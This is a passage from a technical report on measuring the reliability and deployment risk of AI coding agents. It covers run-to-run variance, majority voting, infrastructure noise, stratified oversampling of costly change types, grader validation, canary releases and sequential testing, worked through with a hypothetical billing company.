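2. It repeats the calculation for a whole range of starting beliefs and reports the range of answers. As a simpler illustration, three heads in ten coin tosses might give an estimate anywhere from 29% to 43%, depending on what the observer believed about the coin beforehand. More tosses would narrow the range.
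3. It weights each part by how often users need it.

The weights given to different kinds of questions can matter more than the choice of model. In the HIP-LLM experiments, according to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 84% correct answers, while a user with the opposite ratio would get about 62%.

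HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and that its outcome doesn't depend on earlier tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore exclude agents whose tasks affect each other through memory or tools. This rules out many coding agents, since each change alters the code that the next one has to work with.

### Whether several agents are safer than one

If one agent isn't reliable enough, a company might have three agents check each change and go with the majority. If each agent missed one harmful change in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would miss about three in a million.

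The independence is doubtful. Butler and Finelli describe a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Three reviewing agents could likewise all assume that the queue delivers each invoice only once and approve the second worker.

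Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested voting with AI models in November. Three models read saved web pages and listed the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. In the table, the vote keeps every statement that a majority of the available models report:

| System | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
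| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

Voting corrected 36 of the 37 individual errors, but it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. The remaining error happened when a call to Gemini was lost. Both remaining models then had to report a statement for the vote to keep it, and one omitted it. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if the program that counts the votes failed on 5% of requests, voting would be little better than using the middle model.

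The ten runs per chemical were not independent, and the failures came from only a few chemicals. When the team counted each chemical once instead of ten times, the range for GPT-5-mini's failure rate widened from 0.05–3.6% to 0.4–34%, and the rate could no longer be distinguished from the vote's. The study is still a good reason to compare a group of agents with its best member rather than its average one.

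### How much an agent varies between runs

An agent's inconsistency makes its failure rate harder to measure. Its pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all tasks, where p is its chance of solving each task, so inconsistency lowers pass^k more as k grows. With a resolve rate of 80%, pass^8 is 0.80 for an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks, but only 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, for one that has an 80% chance of solving each task. Any other agent with this resolve rate falls between the two. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0% of trials and had a pass^5 of 32.8%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 7%.

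An agent that always solves the same tasks is easier to manage, because the company can learn which tasks not to give it. An inconsistent agent might succeed on a trial run and fail on the same request the next day. But even a high pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, is not evidence against rare harm, because it counts only failures that the tests detect.

Variation between runs also affects public scores. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The pass@1 from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

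### The Princeton reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied whether more capable agents are also more reliable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the team used the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

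The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. Their twelve metrics cover four areas:

| Area | What the metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs are similar across runs | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Success after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
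| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Confidence is more accurate on average, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | The newest models break far fewer rules |

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved slightly, and much less than accuracy. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. On τ-bench, every model's most common rule violation involved money, such as a wrong charge or refund.

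The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores a perfect 1. The team designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from ability, so a company can't use it without the success rate. Five runs also give only a rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 by chance, instead of 0.

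Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, one scaffold for each and a language model to judge safety, and that other metrics are possible. Neither benchmark consists of changes to a company's code, and models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the study. The study also can't measure very rare harm, because five runs of 26 tasks are only 130 trials. Even a perfect safety record would leave an upper bound of 2.3% on the rate of harm, or 11.5% if the five runs of each task always had the same result.

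### Infrastructure noise

Some of the variation comes from the machines that run the tests. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. With the strictest limits, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limits, 0.5% did, and the success rate was six percentage points higher.

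Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Resources beyond that let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis tools. Under tight limits, the installation used up the memory before they had written any code, while a model that did the mathematics with Python's built-in functions could continue.

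SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, so the effect was smaller. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under three points unless the setups are documented and matched. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because its model responds more slowly when demand is high, but it hasn't measured this.

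Infrastructure errors are a bigger problem for a company looking for rare harm. If 5.8% of 30,000 test runs crashed, the company would have 1,740 crashes to explain, compared with about three harmful changes at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Discarding every run that ran out of memory could hide a real failure, because a billing worker that keeps every invoice in memory would crash the test in the same way.

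## How to build a private evaluation that estimates deployment risk

The billing company can't easily find 30,000 representative tasks, but it can make a useful estimate with a few hundred. It can focus most of its testing on the few kinds of change that could cost the most, correct the estimate for this uneven sampling, and keep measuring as each change goes live.

Companies have already built parts of such an evaluation. Meta built a task set called Harvest from its developers' requests, and Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, describes a similar set at Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor traces accepted code back to the request that produced it, then uses the request as the task and the code as the solution. It also runs controlled experiments on live traffic, which catch changes that satisfy a grader but work badly for developers. *When Coding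 Agents Outpace Review* (2026) reports results for 11 setups on 43 tasks from companies' established codebases, where experts checked 750 separate requirements. The best setup met every requirement on only 14.0% of the tasks.

These projects measure how well agents do the work, but none appears to weight failures by cost or estimate how often an accepted change does harm. The design proposed below combines established methods, though nobody seems to have tested whether the combination predicts a company's losses. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends that companies test agents on their own work, but acknowledges that there is little evidence for this.

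### Stating the claim

The company first writes down what it wants to establish, including the limit that would count as good enough. Its claim might read:

> For code changes that the company's developers request from this version of the agent, the 95% upper bound on the expected loss is below 0.35 units per change, and the failure rate in every group of changes is below 20%.

One unit is $100. A failure is a change that passes the company's ordinary tests and then breaks something, or any damage the agent does while it works. If a person normally reviews each change, an evaluation without that reviewer overestimates the risk.

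The claim uses an upper bound on the failure rate because a low estimate can rest on too little evidence. In Zhao's customer-support example, the limit for serious failures is 2.5%. The hypothetical test result is 1.8%, but its upper bound is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the service. The true rate may still be below the limit, and more testing could show that.

### Collecting the tasks

The company's log of change requests is the best starting point, because it records what developers ask for and how often. Using only merged changes would skew the sample. Jarmak points out that abandoned work and incidents may leave no merged change, and that requiring each change to have tests favours code that is already well tested.

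The company also searches its incident reports, reverted changes and records of flaky test failures. For each incident, it gives the agent the request that led to the faulty change, such as a request for faster invoices. Giving the agent a report of the failure instead would test a different skill, because the report describes what went wrong. An unexplained flaky failure can also become a task in which the agent must determine whether the fault is in the test or the product.

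Incidents are a biased sample because they include only cases where somebody has already failed. The company can correct for this by weighting each task by 1 divided by its chance of selection. For example, if it includes every request that led to an incident and one in 100 of the other requests, each incident request counts once and each of the others counts 100 times.

The company should then compare the finished set with its real work. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examined 2,487 tasks from five public collections and found differences between every pair of collections. It advises teams to check how well a benchmark covers the changes they have completed.

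### Grouping changes by trigger, use and cost

Next, the company sorts its requests by what could trigger a failure, how common the request is and what a failure would cost. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Group | Share of changes | Failure rate | Cost per failure | Share of failures | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 90% | 2% | 1 | 58% | 7% |
| Outside services and settings | 9% | 10% | 5 | 29% | 17% |
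| Queue, workers and payments | 1% | 40% | 50 | 13% | 76% |

Each group's expected loss is its share of changes, times its failure rate, times its cost per failure. Adding the three groups gives

0.9 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.01 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.263 units per change

At 20,000 changes a year, that comes to 5,260 units, or $526,000. The queue group causes about three quarters of this loss, though it makes up only 1% of the changes. The overall success rate is 96.9%, which would look reassuring on its own.

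Finer groups describe the work better but leave fewer tasks in each. For small groups, Zhao suggests partial pooling, a statistical method that pulls each group's estimate towards those of similar groups while keeping some of the difference between them.

### Oversampling the costly group

Suppose the company can run at most 500 tasks. In a sample with the same proportions as its real work, only five would come from the queue group. Even if the agent fails 40% of such tasks, it has an 8% chance of passing all five. If it did, the company would estimate a loss of about 0.06 units per change, less than a quarter of the true figure.

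Taking more tasks from the small groups narrows the estimate considerably. The ranges below assume that the observed failure rates match the true ones:

| Sample | Ordinary | Outside services | Queue | 95% range for loss per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 450 | 45 | 5 | 0.04–0.48 |
| Oversampled | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Narrowest range | 125 | 133 | 242 | 0.22–0.31 |

A proportional sample would need about 8,000 tasks to match the oversampled one. The last row gives the narrowest range, but it needs 242 queue changes and the company's developers request only about 200 a year.

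The company has to reweight the oversampled results before reporting them. The agent would fail 64 of the 500 tasks, or 12.8%, because the sample contains so much difficult work. Weighting each group's failure rate by its real share of changes brings the figure back to 3.1%. Oversampling widens the margin of error on this overall rate from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, because fewer tasks come from the group that makes up most of the work. The best sample depends on whether the company wants to estimate its failure rate or its loss.

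The last row follows a rule called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. To estimate loss, the number of tasks in each group is proportional to

share of changes × cost per failure × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's failure rate. The company doesn't know p in advance, and guessing it from a small trial is risky. If the company first tried 20 ordinary tasks, it would have a 67% chance of seeing no failures. The rule would then set p to zero and assign no further tasks to the group with 90% of the work. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a study that found severe failures of this kind when the trial sample was sparse. A minimum number of tasks for every group prevents them and makes sure that every group has a result to reweight. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead allocates tasks according to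 how much a substitute model's answers vary.

Oversampling works best when failures cluster, and there is some evidence that language models' failures do. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school maths problems with changing names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method learned which values led to failures, tested those more often and reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9% but had failure rates differing by up to a factor of 2.4.

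Code changes are harder to vary automatically than the numbers in a maths problem, so a company can expect a smaller saving. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares 13 ways of choosing test cases on 17 models that classify code, for example as vulnerable or safe. The results varied substantially between tasks and models. The study did not cover code generation, so it is still unclear which method works best for choosing tasks to test coding agents.

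### Grading the results

The company can test ordinary code with its normal tests and extra ones for behaviour they miss. To test queue changes, it needs to control the scheduling or repeat the runs enough times to expose a rare collision, and check that no invoice has two successful charges.

The graders need testing too. Jarmak ran a fake agent that only repeated its instructions and found that some of a benchmark's graders gave it credit. One grader was searching for words that appeared in the instructions, so it gave the agent full marks.

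If a language model does some of the grading, experts should check it on a sample that includes many failures. In Jarmak's example, 1,000 results contain 20 clear defects, so a random sample of 100 would include about two. If the grader missed one of those two, its estimated detection rate would drop by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 defects, one miss would lower the estimate by only 2.5 points.

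False alarms also matter, especially in groups where failures are uncommon. Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 15% of good changes. Among the company's 200 ordinary tasks, it would flag about 33, of which only three would be real failures. Someone has to review the flagged changes and also check a random sample of the others to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

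### Reading the result

In the invented example, the oversampled test gives an expected loss of 0.263 units per change, with an upper bound of 0.31, which satisfies the first part of the claim. The proportional sample would have given an upper bound of 0.45, and the company would have had to reject the same agent for lack of evidence.

The agent fails 40 of the 100 queue tasks, a failure rate with a 95% range of 30% to 50%, so the second part of the claim is false. The company could still use the agent for everything else and leave the queue to its engineers. This would remove about 76% of the expected loss from the agent's changes, though the engineers would also make some mistakes.

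The range accounts only for sampling error. If queue work grew from 1% to 2% of changes, the expected loss would rise to about 0.46 units, well outside the range. The estimate of 50 units per failure is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how many customers a double charge drives away. The company should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible values for the share of queue work and the loss per failure. It should also list what would require a new test, such as a new model or a new kind of customer.

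### Testing after the offline stage

A patch that passes offline tests can still fail under real conditions, so the company keeps testing each change as it gradually rolls it out.

**Replay of past incidents.** The company recreates an old incident and checks whether the new code would fail in the same way, or whether an agent can find the cause. Replay can detect the return of a known failure, but not a new one. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent system for investigating failures in large computer systems, warns that monitoring data expires and that later changes to settings or permissions can alter what the remaining evidence means. The full incident report also states the cause, so an agent under test should see only what engineers could see at the time. Clark and colleagues add that an agent given a frozen record can only read logs, because it can't try an action and see how the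 system responds.

In **fault injection**, testers deliberately crash a worker, delay the card processor's response or deliver an invoice twice. This can expose failures that haven't happened yet, but only if someone thinks of the fault. Jarmak describes killing a worker at five points in its lifecycle, including after an outside effect has happened but before the program has recorded it. At the billing company, that is the gap between charging a card and writing "paid".

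In shadow running, the new version processes copies of real invoices alongside the current version, with its own queue and database and a stand-in for the card processor. Customers see only the current version's results. Shadow running reveals unusual inputs and timing problems under real load. At 10,000 invoices a day, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing a double charge within three days. Shadow running can't reveal failures that depend on how the real card processor behaves.

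**Release to a small share of traffic.** Engineers call this a canary release. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes it as a controlled experiment that randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one. It tests the real service, card processor included, and limits the damage if something goes wrong. But it is slow to reveal rare failures:

| Share of invoices | Time for a 95% chance of a double charge |
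|---|---|
| 1% | 300 days |
| 10% | 30 days |
| 100% | 3 days |

Even these times may be too short for the smaller shares. With 1% of the invoices, two workers would rarely be busy at the same moment, so they might almost never collide.

**Automatic rollback** switches back to the old version when errors pass a limit. It works well for crashes and slow responses, which show up within minutes. The double charge would trigger it only after the nightly query ran, unless the company checked for duplicates continuously. Rolling back also doesn't refund customers who were already charged twice.

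An **error budget** is the number of failures a company will tolerate over a set period. If the billing company allows one double charge per 100,000 invoices, its budget for a 30-day month of 300,000 invoices is three. The fault would use that up in about three days, and the team would then pause risky releases until it had found the cause. A month with no double charges would support an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the double-charge rate, by the rule of three. An error budget reveals slow, steady harm that no single release test would catch, but only after some customers have been harmed.

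The company can also use the later stages to check the offline estimate. If it predicted that 3% of changes would fail but had to roll back or repair 6%, its tasks or graders are missing something. Serious failures are rare, so checking the predicted loss in the queue group this way could take years.

### Stopping a test early

The company doesn't always have to run every task it planned. In a *sequential test*, it updates the evidence after each result and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide either way.

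Suppose a company wants to know whether the agent fails about 10% of queue tasks, which would be acceptable, or about 40%. The evidence score starts at 1. A failure is four times as likely if the rate is 40% than if it is 10% (0.4 ÷ 0.1), so each failure multiplies the score by 4. A success is two thirds as likely (0.6 ÷ 0.9), so each success multiplies it by 2/3. To keep the chance of either wrong decision at about 5%, the company rejects the agent when the score reaches 19 and accepts it when the score falls to 1/19. Three failures in a row at the start are enough to reject the agent, and eight successes in a row are enough to accept it. If the true rate is 40%, the test takes about ten tasks on average instead of 100.

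Ten tasks can show that the agent is unsuitable for queue work, but they leave the failure rate very uncertain. The company would still need the larger sample to estimate its loss.

The saving is smaller when failures are rare and the agent is good. To distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 1% with the same error rates, the company would need 326 clean tasks in a row. But if the agent caused harm twice in the first 185 tasks, the test would end by then and the company would reject the agent.

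*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this method into a testing tool for AI agents that can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". If the required pass rate is 85% and an agent passes 45 of 50 runs, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. A release goes ahead after a pass, stops after a fail, and goes to a person after an inconclusive result.

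In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs per check from 100 to 22. But every run passed, so the experiments show only how soon the test can clear an agent that never fails. They don't show how reliably it catches an agent that has become worse. A test for a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% would take about 54 runs on average by the paper's formulas, whether or not the drop had happened. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 100.

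Sequential tests are also useful for canary releases, where engineers want to check the results continually. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix has used them to find bugs and slowdowns in new releases, with a program that stops the canary automatically.

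### Objections to private evaluation

Past incidents may be a poor guide to future ones. A test set built from last year's double charges would miss a new fault in currency conversion. Random sampling from recent requests helps because it includes work that has not yet gone wrong, and fault injection can cover some events that have never happened. The company can also build its groups from incidents in the first half of a year and check how many from the second half fit them. If many don't, the estimate deserves little trust. Some uncertainty would remain even after a good result. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough.

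Small firms may have too few queue changes to estimate an agent's failure rate precisely. A firm with 1,000 changes a year and the same mix of work would have only ten. Even if an agent handled all ten safely, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%. Jarmak warns that an established public benchmark may tell a company more than a handful of private tasks with poor tests. Several small firms could label their tasks with the same triggers and pool the results, so that each learns from the others' queue failures without seeing their code. This would extend Zhao's partial pooling from groups within one service to groups across companies, and it would work only if failures are similar across the companies' queues. Until they can pool results, small firms can add a few tasks of their own to a public benchmark such as Incident-Arena, which checks both whether a repair works and whether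 it is safe.

Outsiders can't check a private score or compare it with another company's. Epoch AI, for example, takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's own leaderboard. The billing company doesn't need a comparable score to decide whether to use an agent, but a customer or an insurer might want proof of the result. Publishing the method while keeping the tasks private, as Meta and Cursor have done, lets readers judge the reasoning but not check the scores. An independent evaluator could run the tests inside the company and publish the failure rate and range for each group. The evaluator should draw the tasks from the full log, because a company that picks its own tasks can leave out those the agent handles badly.

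Private tasks also become outdated. Cursor refreshes its set every few months, and Jarmak recommends running the old and new sets side by side for a while so that a change in the tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the agent. Each refresh takes work but limits the damage from leaks. A task can leak when the company sends it to an AI developer's servers or when an engineer posts the solution online. The requests may also contain passwords or customer data, and removing these can remove the details that made a task hard. Jarmak advises companies to limit access, set rules for how long they keep the data, and record who has seen each task.

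Preparing the tasks would cost far more than running them. At the price Vals AI measured for Claude Opus 5, running 500 tasks once would cost about $645. If an engineer took two hours to prepare and check each task, at $100 an hour, the set would cost $100,000. This is probably worthwhile for the billing company, because the queue group alone accounts for $400,000 of its expected yearly loss. The firm with 1,000 changes would expect to lose only about $26,000 a year in total, so it would do better to check its ten queue changes by hand and release them slowly.
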